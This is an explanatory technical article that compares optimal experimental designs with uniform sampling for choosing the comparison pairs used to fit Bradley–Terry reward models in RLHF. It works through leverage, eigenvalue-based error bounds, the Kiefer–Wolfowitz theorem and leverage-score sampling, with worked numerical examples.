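# How much optimal design improves reward error bounds over uniform sampling of comparisons

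## What do uniform sampling and optimal design mean when learning a reward from comparisons?

A reward model is a statistical model that scores a language model's responses, with higher scores meant for responses people would like more. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to human judgements, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. Most of the judgements are comparisons, in which a labeller reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert attributes the success of this kind of data to the fact that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good answer themselves.

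Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. Generating responses is much cheaper, so a developer can easily have many more candidate pairs than it can afford to label. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) propose generating a large pool of responses and sending only the most informative pairs to labellers. The simple alternative is to pick pairs at random. According to slides from Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, well-chosen comparisons could cut annotation costs by 80%. Whether a saving that large is possible depends on the candidate pairs and on how error is measured, so both need exact definitions.

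### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual model of a comparison goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each response has a hidden reward, and the probability that a labeller prefers the first response to the second depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the difference is u, the probability is

σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

This is the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

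In the linear version, a feature vector φ of d numbers describes each response together with its prompt. The reward is the weighted sum φ·θ*, where θ* is an unknown list of d weights. The pair feature vector z is the feature vector of the first response minus that of the second, so the reward difference is z·θ* and the labeller prefers the first response with probability σ(z·θ*). *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) takes φ from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed and holds it fixed, so only the d weights are learned. Fixing φ is a simplification, because in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the features could also change during reward training.

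Since only differences matter, some things about the reward are beyond the reach of any comparison. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states in a formal proposition. The same can happen to a whole feature. In a small example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have the feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference has the form (0, 1) up to sign, so the first feature cancels, and no number of labels on this pair will help to estimate the first weight. The error bounds for θ* therefore need a pool in which the pair feature vectors span all d dimensions. (Where they do not, one can drop the directions in which no pair differs.)

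The pool is the set of N candidate pairs, and the label budget n is the number of human comparisons the developer can afford.

### Fitting the weights

Write yᵢ = 1 if the labeller chose the first response of the i-th labelled pair, and yᵢ = 0 otherwise. The log-loss of a candidate θ is

L(θ) = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(zᵢ·θ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(zᵢ·θ)) ].

A label adds more to the loss when θ assigns a lower probability to the actual choice. It adds about 0.11 at a probability of 90% and about 2.3 at 10%. The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ is the θ with the smallest total loss. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics* that computing θ̂ is ordinary logistic regression on the pair feature vectors, without an intercept. The statistical theory of logistic regression, including experimental design, therefore applies here.

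Suppose the reward has one feature and ten labellers compare the same pair, with z = 1. If seven choose the first response, the best fit makes σ(θ̂) equal to 0.7, which gives θ̂ = log(7/3), or about 0.85. If all ten choose the first response, the loss keeps falling as θ grows, so there is no finite estimate. This can happen when few labels provide information about a feature, and theorists guard against it. Zhu and colleagues limit θ to a fixed maximum length. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty on the length of θ and then projects the estimate onto a ball of radius one.

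### Covariance and leverage

How precisely the labels determine θ* depends on which directions the labelled pairs cover. Let π(z) be the share of the labels that goes to pair z. The pair-feature covariance is the weighted average

V(π) = Σ π(z) zzᵀ,

where zzᵀ is the d × d table of products of the entries of z. For any direction u of length one, uᵀV(π)u is the average squared length of the pair feature vectors along u. The eigenvalues of V(π) are the values of this average along the d principal directions of the data, and the minimum eigenvalue, λmin, is the smallest average to be found in any direction.

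In two dimensions, we can draw each pair as an arrow from the origin. Suppose the horizontal axis shows the difference in tone and the vertical axis the difference in factual accuracy, and most pairs in the pool differ a lot in tone but very little in accuracy. The arrows then fill an ellipse that is long horizontally and thin vertically. The large eigenvalue corresponds to the long axis and λmin to the thin one. The uncertainty about θ* also forms an ellipse, but it is narrow along the tone axis, where the labels carry plenty of information, and wide along the accuracy axis.

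The leverage of a pair is zᵀV(π)⁻¹z. It is small for an arrow well inside the cloud and large for an arrow that sticks out in a direction where the cloud is thin. Lecture notes from the University of Washington show that, in a linear model where each observation has noise of variance one, the variance of the predicted value for z is exactly zᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹z. Here XᵀX is the sum of zzᵀ over all n observations, which equals n times V(π), so the variance is the leverage divided by n.

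Comparisons need one correction. The slope of the logistic curve, σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), scales the information in a label. This is the curvature. It is largest, at 1/4, when the two responses are equally good, and at a reward difference of 3 it has fallen to about 0.045. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a newcomer, whose result says little about the strength of either. For large n, the variance of the predicted reward difference is approximately

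zᵀH(π)⁻¹z / n, with H(π) = Σ π(z) σ′(z·θ*) zzᵀ.

If all pairs in the pool are close contests, H(π) is about V(π)/4, and the variance is about four times the leverage divided by n. With uneven contests, the factor differs from pair to pair. But if the reward differences stay within a fixed range, the curvature has a positive lower bound, so the leverage still gives the right order of magnitude.

### Two ways to spend the label budget

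Under uniform sampling, the developer draws each pair to label at random from the pool, with probability 1/N for every pair on every draw. The covariance is then the plain average of zzᵀ over the pool, written Σ. This is close to the usual practice, which according to Scheid and colleagues is to generate several responses to each prompt and pick two of them at random. If every prompt has the same number of responses, that amounts to a uniform draw over all pairs that share a prompt.

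A design replaces the equal probabilities with chosen weights π(z), which are nonnegative and add up to one. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each weight as the share of labels that a comparison receives as the budget grows. There are two common ways to turn the weights into a list of pairs. Han and colleagues draw n pairs at random with probabilities π(z), mainly because this makes the mathematics easier. Scheid and colleagues give each pair its share of the budget as a whole number of labels. According to the University of Washington notes, rounding up adds at most d(d+1)/2 labels for a design that uses no more than that many different pairs, which is a small excess when the budget is large. Both methods can send the same pair to labellers many times, so Du and colleagues also work out a version for a finite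 pool in which each pair gets at most one label.

An optimal design is the set of weights that does best on a stated criterion. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of V(π), which minimises the volume of the uncertainty ellipse. A G-optimal design minimises the largest leverage in the pool. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two designs are the same, so the largest leverage can be minimised by maximising the determinant, which is easier to optimise. Outside language models, *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) also uses a D-optimal design to control the worst prediction variance when asking participants to compare possible allocations.

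The developer can compute such a design before collecting any labels, because V(π) depends only on the features. The curvature, however, also depends on θ*, which the labels are meant to estimate. Statisticians call a design locally optimal when the best weights depend on the unknown parameters in this way, and *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) studies such designs. A common solution is to plan as if θ* = 0, so that either item in a pair is equally likely to be preferred. The curvature is then the same for all pairs, and the Bradley–Terry problem reduces to the linear one, as *Optimal 2ᴷ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) notes.

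One could instead choose each pair after seeing the labels on earlier pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) develops adaptive methods that do this. Scheid and colleagues consider it impractical to wait for a labeller's answer before choosing the next pair, and Lambert's account of vendors who deliver in weekly batches supports this view. The comparison with uniform sampling is also clearest for a design fixed in advance, because both methods then start with the same information.

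### A pool with one unusual pair

A very simple pool will serve to compare the two methods. It has d = 2 features and N pairs. In N − 1 of the pairs the responses differ only in the first feature, with z = (1, 0). In the remaining pair they differ only in the second, with z = (0, 1). Under uniform sampling the covariance is

Σ = diag( (N − 1)/N, 1/N ),

a matrix with these two numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For N above 2 the minimum eigenvalue is 1/N. Inverting Σ gives a leverage of N/(N − 1) for each of the common pairs and a leverage of N for the unusual one. With a thousand pairs, that is about 1.001 against 1,000.

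### Three measures of error

How much a design improves on uniform sampling depends on how we score the estimate θ̂. The error in the weights is e = θ̂ − θ*.

- Parameter error is ‖e‖², the squared distance between the estimated and the true weights.
- Worst-pair error is the largest value of |z·e| over the pool, that is, the largest mistake in any predicted reward difference.
- Average error is the mean of (z·e)² over the pool, which equals eᵀΣe.

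In the pool with one unusual pair and N = 1,000, an estimate that is off by 0.1 in the first weight and by 1 in the second has a parameter error of 1.01 and a worst-pair error of 1. Its average error is only about 0.011, because the large mistake affects one pair in a thousand. This estimate would be good enough for someone who cares about typical pairs, but not for someone who needs every pair to be right, perhaps because the unusual one concerns a rare but dangerous request.

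Parameter error also depends on the units of the features. If the developer doubles the scale of the second feature, the second weight and its error both halve, although no predicted reward difference changes. The other two measures do not depend on the units. Each measure also has its own best design. In the linear model of the University of Washington notes, the G-optimal design minimises the largest expected squared error over the pool, while the A-optimal design minimises the expected parameter error by minimising the trace of V(π)⁻¹. Zhao and Jun reject both goals for preference learning. They want the model to get the sign of z·θ* right for every pair, so a wide margin of error does no harm if it lies entirely on one side of zero.

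Published bounds on average error may average over the labelled pairs rather than the pool. For example, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the square root of the average of (z·e)² over the labelled pairs is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n). This average is close to the pool average under uniform sampling once n is large enough, because the labelled pairs then resemble the pool, but the two can differ greatly under a design, where the labelled pairs follow the weights π.

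Zhu and colleagues' bound is also on an unsquared error, of order √(d/n), whereas variances and mean squared errors are of order d/n. With d = 100 features and n = 10,000 labels, ignoring constants, the squared error is about 0.01 and the unsquared error about 0.1. The distinction matters most for ratios, because a design that divides the squared error by 100 divides the unsquared error by only 10. Two correct analyses of the same pool and the same two methods can therefore give factors of 100 and 10. Since squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, the ratio of squared errors is how many times more labels the weaker method would need to match the stronger one.

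## What error does uniform sampling guarantee, and why does the minimum eigenvalue appear?

The standard guarantee for uniform sampling starts from a bound on the average error over the labelled pairs, and that bound contains no eigenvalue. The minimum eigenvalue appears when theorists convert it into a bound on parameter error or worst-pair error. A small eigenvalue does make the parameters harder to estimate, but for worst-pair error it may only reflect the units of the features.

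### The bound in the covariance norm

Let Σ̂ be the average of zzᵀ over the n labelled pairs. Under uniform sampling it is a random approximation to the pool's Σ. For the error e = θ̂ − θ*, the number eᵀΣ̂e is the average squared error over the labelled pairs, and its square root is the length of e in the covariance norm. Let L be the length of the longest pair feature vector in the pool and B the limit on the length of θ. In full, the bound of Zhu and colleagues is that, for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

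√( eᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)e ) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ),

with γ = 1 / (2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)).

Here C is a constant that does not depend on the pool, and γ is the curvature at a reward difference of LB, the largest difference that the two limits allow. No label can have a lower curvature. In the original paper, L limits the feature vector of a single response, so z can be twice as long, and the proof uses 2LB where the statement has LB. With L defined as the length of the longest z, LB is correct. The factor of two matters because doubling LB from 3 to 6 raises 1/γ² from about 490 to about 164,000.

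The term λB² covers the case where the labelled pairs miss a direction entirely, so Σ̂ has no inverse. λ is used only in the proof and does not affect the estimate. Since θ̂ and θ* both have length at most B, the error has length at most 2B, so adding λI to Σ̂ raises the error's squared norm by at most 4λB². Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ)) / (B²γ²n), which makes the two terms under the root equal. With this choice, the error bound in a direction that no labelled pair covers is a constant times B, which is no better than the bound the length limit already gives. If Σ̂ has an inverse, λ can be zero, and the rest of this section assumes this.

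Newer bounds have the same form. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the error in a covariance norm by a term of order √(d/n), a regularisation term, and a term for errors in the features.

### Why no eigenvalue appears

The proof compares how sharply the loss curves with how noisy its slope is. Let ℓ(θ) be the log-loss per label. Its matrix of second derivatives is the average of σ′(z·θ)zzᵀ over the labelled pairs, which is at least γΣ̂ for every permitted θ. The loss therefore rises at least as fast as a parabola:

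ℓ(θ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ*) + g·e + (γ/2) eᵀΣ̂e,

where g is the gradient of ℓ at θ*. Because θ̂ minimises the loss, ℓ(θ̂) is no larger than ℓ(θ*), so (γ/2) eᵀΣ̂e ≤ −g·e. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds −g·e by √(gᵀΣ̂⁻¹g) times √(eᵀΣ̂e), and rearranging gives

eᵀΣ̂e ≤ (4/γ²) gᵀΣ̂⁻¹g.

The gradient contains only label noise. It equals −(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − σ(zᵢ·θ*)) zᵢ, and each bracket has mean zero and variance at most 1/4. The labels are independent, so the cross terms vanish in expectation, and the expected value of gᵀΣ̂⁻¹g is at most

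(1/(4n²)) Σᵢ zᵢᵀΣ̂⁻¹zᵢ.

The terms of this sum are the leverages of the labelled pairs. Whatever the pairs are, these leverages average exactly d, because their average is the trace of Σ̂⁻¹Σ̂, which is the d × d identity matrix. The expected value is therefore at most d/(4n), and

E[eᵀΣ̂e] ≤ d / (γ²n).

The eigenvalues cancel in the average error. If the labels give little information about some direction, the error in that direction is large, but the labelled pairs also differ little along it, so the error has little effect on the average. In the pool of a thousand pairs where one unusual pair has leverage 1,000, the average leverage is still 2, the number of features.

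To get a bound that holds with high probability, Zhu and colleagues apply a tail inequality for quadratic forms, which adds the log(1/δ). They leave C unspecified, but one can work it out for λ = 0. The noise in each label takes two values that are one unit apart, and the tail inequality then gives

eᵀΣ̂e ≤ ( d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ) ) / (γ²n),

so C = √3 is large enough. With d = 100 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 141, so 95% confidence costs about 41% more than the bound on the expected value.

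The curvature term makes the bound looser than necessary. For large n, the average error is at most about d/(γn), which has one factor of 1/γ, while the bound has two. If all pairs are nearly evenly matched, the average error is about 4d/n and the bound is 16d/n. At LB = 3, the extra factor is about 22. This factor is the same for any choice of pairs from the pool, so it cancels when we compare uniform sampling with a design using the same bound for both.

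The assumption that the reward is linear matters more, because for nonlinear rewards the bound from Zhu and colleagues gains a term that does not shrink as n grows. This term is proportional to how strongly the reward function can curve.

### From the covariance norm to parameter error

Suppose for now that Σ̂ is close to the pool's Σ. Because λmin is the smallest average squared length in any direction, eᵀΣe is at least λmin‖e‖². Dividing by λmin gives

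‖e‖² ≤ C² (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²nλmin).

The minimum eigenvalue enters the guarantee through this division, which loosens the bound unless the whole error lies along the weakest direction of the data. In a large sample of close contests, the expected parameter error is about 4/n times the trace of Σ⁻¹, which is the sum of the inverse eigenvalues. The bound in effect replaces every term of that sum with the largest one, 1/λmin, giving d/λmin. If d = 100, with 99 eigenvalues equal to 1 and one equal to 0.001, the sum is 1,099, while d/λmin is 100,000, about 91 times as much.

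Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, show that the sum of the inverse eigenvalues, trace(Σ̂⁻¹), determines how small a parameter error can be guaranteed for Bradley–Terry data, up to logarithmic and curvature factors. For any fixed list of pairs, labelled equally often or not, and large enough n, no estimator can guarantee an error below a constant times trace(Σ̂⁻¹)/n over all θ* that keep the reward differences within a given range. The maximum likelihood estimate reaches this level up to those factors, and the number of labels it needs to do so does not depend on the minimum eigenvalue.

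The conversion can overstate parameter error by a factor of up to d, but the error is still large when λmin is small, because the sum of the inverse eigenvalues is always at least 1/λmin. A developer who needs the weights themselves, for example to measure how much labellers care about accuracy, needs labels in the weak direction.

### From the covariance norm to worst-pair error

For the worst pair, no eigenvalue is necessary. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for any pair z,

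(z·e)² ≤ (zᵀΣ⁻¹z) × (eᵀΣe).

Write K for the largest leverage in the pool under uniform sampling. Then

max (z·e)² ≤ K C² (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n).

The minimum eigenvalue appears only if one replaces K by something easier to compute. A pair of length ‖z‖ has leverage at most ‖z‖²/λmin, so K ≤ L²/λmin, and the bound becomes

max (z·e)² ≤ (L²/λmin) C² (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n).

Each of these inequalities is loose. The first allows for an error vector that points in the worst direction for a single pair. A typical error spreads over d directions, and the variance for a given pair is of the order of its leverage divided by n, without the factor d. Li and Xu show that the best possible rate for the largest squared error over the labelled pairs is the largest leverage divided by n, and that the maximum likelihood estimate attains this rate for large n, up to curvature factors and the logarithm of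 the number of responses. The bound with K × d is therefore too large by roughly a factor of d.

If an analyst uses K × d/n for uniform sampling but calculates the variance directly for a design, the design appears better by an extra factor of d that comes entirely from the proof. Using the same inequality for both makes the comparison fair, because the factor of d cancels.

Replacing K with L²/λmin loosens the bound by a factor that depends on the pool and can be anywhere from 1 (no loss) to arbitrarily large.

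### Two pools with the same minimum eigenvalue

Consider a pool of four pairs with the feature vectors (1, ε), (1, −ε), (−1, ε) and (−1, −ε), where ε is small. The two features might be a difference in tone and a difference in length, with length in units so large that the numbers come out tiny. The covariance is

Σ = diag(1, ε²),

so λmin = ε². The leverage of every pair is 1²/1 + ε²/ε² = 2, which equals d. Since leverages under uniform sampling average d, the largest can never be below d, and here it is as small as possible. The eigenvalue bound gives L²/λmin = (1 + ε²)/ε², which exceeds the true value by a factor of about 1/(2ε²). For ε = 0.1 the bound is 101 instead of 2. For ε = 0.01 it is 10,001.

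With ε² = 0.001, this pool and the pool of a thousand pairs with one unusual pair both have a minimum eigenvalue of 0.001 and an L²/λmin of about 1,000. But the largest leverage is 2 in this pool and 1,000 in the other. Every pair in this pool carries some information about the weak feature. In the other pool, 999 pairs carry none, so the estimate of the second weight depends on how often the random draw picks the remaining pair. A developer therefore cannot tell from the minimum eigenvalue whether uniform sampling is adequate.

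Rescaling the features can change λmin but not the leverages. If the developer multiplies the second feature in the four-pair pool by 1/ε, so that the entries ±ε become ±1, the covariance becomes the identity matrix and λmin rises from ε² to 1, but the leverages stay at 2. The leverages stay the same under any invertible linear change of features. If A is the matrix of the change, z becomes Az and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, so A cancels in zᵀΣ⁻¹z. Rescaling therefore cannot remove the large leverage of the unusual pair.

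Rescaling also changes the constant γ, even though the reward differences stay the same, because γ depends on the lengths L and B, which change with the units. Li and Xu avoid this problem by assuming a limit on the reward differences of the labelled pairs instead of separate limits on the lengths of z and θ.

### How many random labels cover the pool?

So far we have assumed that Σ̂, the covariance of the labelled pairs, is close to Σ, but uniform sampling does not guarantee this. In the pool with one unusual pair, 1,000 random labels have about a 37% chance of missing that pair, in which case Σ̂ has no inverse. The developer needs about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of including it.

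The general requirement depends on the largest leverage. Chen and Price (2017), in *Active Regression via Linear-Sample Sparsification*, prove it with a matrix version of the Chernoff bound, the standard tool for showing that an average of many independent terms stays near its expected value. In each draw, a single pair can contribute at most K/n to the covariance, measured relative to Σ. If K is large, a few rare draws matter a great deal and the average is unstable. Their result is that

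n ≥ 6K log(d/δ) / η²

labels are enough for uᵀΣ̂u to lie within a factor 1 ± η of uᵀΣu in every direction u at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. With η = 1/2, the average squared error over the pool is at most twice that over the labelled pairs, and the bounds above hold for the pool with an extra factor of 2.

Chen and Price define the same K equivalently as the largest squared reward difference that any reward function θ whose squared difference averages 1 over the pool can give to a single pair. When K is large, a reward function can give nearly equal rewards to the two items in most pairs but very different rewards in some pair, and labels on randomly chosen pairs will rarely reveal that difference.

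The factor log d comes from the coupon collector's problem, the question of how many random draws it takes to see every item in a set. Suppose the pool has 100 equally common features and each pair differs in exactly one of them, by one unit. Then K takes its smallest possible value, d = 100. A developer who picks pairs by hand can cover all the features with 100 labels, but random draws take about 519 on average. Chen and Price construct cases in which learning from random draws needs at least on the order of K log d labels, so a better proof could not remove the logarithm in general.

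Without a limit on the length of θ, Bradley–Terry data may give no finite estimate, even when the pool is well covered. Li and Xu prove that a finite estimate exists with high probability once n exceeds roughly K√d, multiplied by logarithmic factors and the cube of a curvature factor. For the worst-pair error to reach its best rate, they require n to exceed about K × d, again up to such factors. Both conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

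### The comparison with leverage-score sampling

Leverage-score sampling corrects for rare directions while still drawing pairs at random. The developer computes each pair's leverage under uniform sampling, draws pairs with probability proportional to it, and divides each label's weight in the loss by its pair's probability of being drawn. The weighted covariance then has the same expected value as under uniform sampling, but no draw can contribute more than d/n to it, so d replaces K. In the pool with one unusual pair, that pair receives half the labels on average.

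Chen and Price compare how many labels several methods need before the average squared prediction error is at most a constant times the noise.

| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | O(K log d) |
| Leverage-score sampling | Θ(d log d) |
| Standard volume sampling | at least of order K |
| Rescaled volume sampling | O(d log d) |
| Method of Chen and Price | O(d) |

Volume sampling draws whole sets of points, favouring sets that span a large volume. The table's entry for uniform sampling goes back to *On the stability and accuracy of least squares approximations* (Cohen, Davenport and Leviatan, 2011), which studies how many features a least squares fit can have, for a given number of random samples, before it becomes unstable. With d = 100 and K = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the table gives about 46,000 labels for uniform sampling, 460 for leverage-score sampling and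 100 for the method of Chen and Price. That method chooses each draw based on the pairs already drawn, which avoids the coupon collector's problem.

K can be smaller than the size of the pool. One example from Chen and Price is fitting a polynomial with d coefficients on an interval. Uniform sampling requires at least on the order of d² points, because a polynomial can stay small over most of the interval and rise steeply at the ends. Drawing more points near the ends reduces this to about d log d.

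These figures are for linear regression, where each label is a number and the fit is by least squares. The covariance results also apply unchanged to comparisons, because they involve only the feature vectors. The label counts do not necessarily apply, since a yes-or-no label provides less information when one option is strongly favored. The nearest results for comparisons concern models that apply a fixed smooth curve to z·θ, as the Bradley–Terry model does. Gajjar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Improved Leverage Score Sampling for Constrained Active Linear Regression* that leverage-score sampling handles such models with a number of labels nearly proportional to d at fixed accuracy. However, they measure error in the predicted label, and a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 can correspond to a large error in the reward difference.

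Gajjar and colleagues show, still for linear regression, that even d can be larger than necessary when θ is known to lie in a limited set. In a two-feature example, the first weight can be anywhere between −1 and 1, but the second only between −0.1 and 0.1. If the second label is also known to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, leaving it out adds at most 0.01 to the squared error. They adjust the leverages for such limits and replace d with an effective dimension that is never larger. A limit on the length of θ, which Zhu and colleagues impose, is a simple case. It helps most in directions where the pairs differ so little that the limit is more informative than the labels.

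The logarithm in the table may matter less in practice than in theory. In initial experiments, Shimizu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Active Learning via Dependent Leverage Score Sampling*, found that the O(d) method of Chen and Price did no better than independent leverage-score sampling, and they suspect large constants are the reason. Their alternative keeps the leverage-score probabilities but makes it unlikely that two similar points are both drawn. On problems from physics and engineering, it needed up to 50% fewer labels than independent sampling for the same accuracy.

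## What error does an optimal design guarantee?

Under uniform sampling, the average leverage over the pool is d, but the largest leverage, K, can be far higher. An optimal design lowers the largest leverage to exactly d in any pool. The variance for a pair is its leverage divided by the number of labels, n, up to curvature, so uniform sampling needs K/d times as many labels as the optimal design to reach the same worst-pair variance.

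### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

The theorem shows that D-optimal and G-optimal designs coincide. If the pair feature vectors span all d dimensions, a design is optimal in both senses exactly when its largest leverage is d.

The best achievable value therefore depends only on the number of features, not on the size of the pool or how common each kind of pair is.

One half of the proof shows that the largest leverage is at least d under any design. The average leverage, weighted by each pair's share of the labels, is exactly d for the same reason as under uniform sampling, and the largest leverage can't be below the average.

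The other half shows that the design with the largest determinant reaches this limit. Take any design and move a small share ε of the labels to one pair z, scaling down all the other weights to make room. The covariance becomes (1 − ε)V(π) + εzzᵀ, and as ε grows from zero, the log determinant changes at the rate

zᵀV(π)⁻¹z − d.

If some pair has a leverage above d, this rate is positive, so giving that pair more labels raises the determinant. The determinant can't increase further at its maximum, so no leverage there exceeds d. Every pair that receives labels then has a leverage of exactly d, because otherwise the weighted average would fall below d.

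The argument also works in reverse, so a design under which no leverage exceeds d must be optimal. This follows because the function −log det V(π) is convex. In their textbook on bandit problems, where a learner chooses among options with unknown rewards, Lattimore and Szepesvári explain that a point minimises a convex function over a convex set exactly when no small step within the set would lower it. A developer can therefore check a proposed design just by computing the leverages.

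For example, suppose six of the ten pairs in a pool have z = (1, 0), three have z = (1, 1) and one has z = (0, 2). Under uniform sampling, the leverages of these three types of pair are 1.30, 1.85 and 6.67, respectively. The optimal design gives 4/15 of the labels to the (1, 0) pairs, 4/15 to the (1, 1) pairs and 7/15 to the (0, 2) pair, which makes every leverage exactly 2.

### From weights to a list of pairs

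By the same theorem, some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 different pairs. This is the number of separate entries in a symmetric d × d matrix, and so the dimension of the space containing the matrices zzᵀ. V(π) is a weighted average of these matrices, and by Carathéodory's theorem a weighted average in a k-dimensional space needs at most k + 1 points. The pairs that the design labels all satisfy zᵀV(π)⁻¹z = d, which removes one dimension and lowers the limit to d(d+1)/2. With 100 features, 5,050 different pairs are enough, however large the pool is.

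The Frank–Wolfe algorithm starts from a design that covers all d dimensions, such as uniform weights. At each step, it finds the pair with the largest leverage and shifts weight to it from all the others by the amount that raises the determinant most. It stops when the largest leverage is within a chosen factor of d, such as the 3/2 that Scheid and colleagues use.

Rounding each share up to a whole number of labels, as Scheid and colleagues do, can add up to one label for every pair in the design. Their theorem requires n ≥ d², and at that minimum the excess can be about half the budget. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* avoids this by first setting aside d(d+1)/2 labels and then rounding up the shares of the rest. Ignoring curvature, the worst-pair variance is then at most

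d / (n − d(d+1)/2).

With 100 features and 10,000 labels, this is about 0.020, twice the ideal value of d/n. With 100,000 labels, it is 5% above the ideal. In the ten-pair pool, setting aside three labels from a budget of 100 leaves 97. Rounding up gives 26, 26 and 46 labels, 98 in total. These counts assume that labellers can judge the same pair many times independently.

### A bound for each pair in the pool

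A small variance makes a large error unlikely, but a guarantee needs a probability. Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, prove one for the maximum likelihood estimate. Write v(z) = zᵀH(π)⁻¹z / n for the large-sample variance of the predicted reward difference, where π now stands for the actual shares of the labels, and let m be the number of different pairs that receive labels. For any one pair z, with probability at least 1 − δ,

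|z·e| ≤ 3.5 √( v(z) log(2(2 + m)/δ) ),

as long as v(z) ≤ 1/M for every labelled pair, with M = d + log(6(2 + m)/δ).

The number of features affects the bound only through v(z). The error z·e is approximately a single weighted sum of the label noise, and such a sum rarely exceeds a few standard deviations, however many features there are. The approximation needs a correction because the curvature at the estimate differs from the curvature at θ*. This correction can grow with √d, but the condition on v(z) keeps it small.

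To cover all N pairs in the pool at once, one applies the bound to each pair with δ/N in place of δ. Let γ be a lower bound on the curvature. Under an optimal design v(z) is at most d/(γn), ignoring rounding, so

max (z·e)² ≤ 12.25 d log(2N(2 + m)/δ) / (γn).

For fixed curvature, the squared error is therefore of order d log(N/δ)/n, apart from a small contribution from m. The size of the pool has little effect on the bound. With d = 100, m = 5,050 and δ = 0.05, increasing the pool from 100,000 pairs to ten million raises it by about 19%.

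The condition on v(z) is more demanding, because it requires n to be at least dM/γ, which is roughly d²/γ. For the pool of 100,000 pairs, and if all contests are close, that means about 55,000 labels, including those set aside for rounding. Zhao and Jun restate the theorem with 2.4 instead of 3.5, but with

M = 64( d log 6 + log((2 + m)/δ) ).

This raises the minimum to about 5.2 million labels. The true requirement may be much lower than either figure. Jun and colleagues observed in experiments that v(z) had to stay below a constant, but found no case that required the much stricter limit of order 1/d. They leave the best condition as an open problem.

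The bound also requires that the choice of pairs not depend on the labels. A design computed from the features alone meets this requirement. An adaptive method violates it by using earlier labels to choose later pairs, so Zhao and Jun's adaptive algorithm ends by collecting new labels on all the pairs from its main rounds and fitting the final reward model to those labels.

### A bound for every direction at once

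Scheid and colleagues take a different route. They first prove that, with high probability, θ* lies in an ellipsoid around the estimate, and then ask how large an error the ellipsoid allows for any pair. Let A be the sum of zzᵀ over the labelled pairs, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(z·e)² ≤ (zᵀA⁻¹z) × (eᵀAe).

The design makes the left factor at most about d/n for every pair. The right factor is the squared size of the ellipsoid, which is of order d up to logarithmic factors because the noise can move the estimate in d directions. The squared error is therefore at most of order d²/n, and the error itself at most of order d/√n.

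Scheid and colleagues state the result as a bound on regret, which is the reward lost on the worst prompt when one picks the response with the highest estimated reward. If the estimate ranks the wrong response first, the loss is no larger than the error in the predicted difference between that response and the best one. With feature vectors and θ* of length at most one, and a design within a factor of 3/2 of the optimum, their bound is

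regret ≤ 30 √(d/n) [ √( 2 log(1/δ) + d log((1 + 4n)/d^(1−1/d)) ) + 1/√d ]

with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 100, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is about 28, although under these assumptions the regret can never exceed 2. The bound only falls below 2 at about 32 million labels. It is useful for showing how the error scales, but not for setting a budget. For comparison, the bound of Jun and colleagues for a pool of 100,000 close contests, with the same d, n and δ, is about 1.1.

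The large constant comes partly from curvature, which is at least 0.1 when reward differences lie between −2 and 2 and so contributes a factor of 10. Projecting the estimate onto the unit ball contributes another factor of 2. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves a tighter ellipsoid, whose squared size grows with 1/γ instead of 1/γ². *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* combines this ellipsoid with the rounded design to obtain a squared error of order (d log(1/δ) + d² log n)/n.

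An optimal design has a worst-pair variance of d/n. The bound on squared error multiplies this by log(N/δ) for a finite list of N pairs, giving d log(N/δ)/n, and by d for all directions at once, giving d²/n. The finite-list bound is tighter when log(N/δ) is well below d. With 100 features, 100,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, log(N/δ) is about 14.5, so this bound is smaller by a factor of about 7, ignoring constants. The two rates are comparable when the number of candidates grows exponentially with d, as in the example Scheid and colleagues use to prove their matching lower bound.

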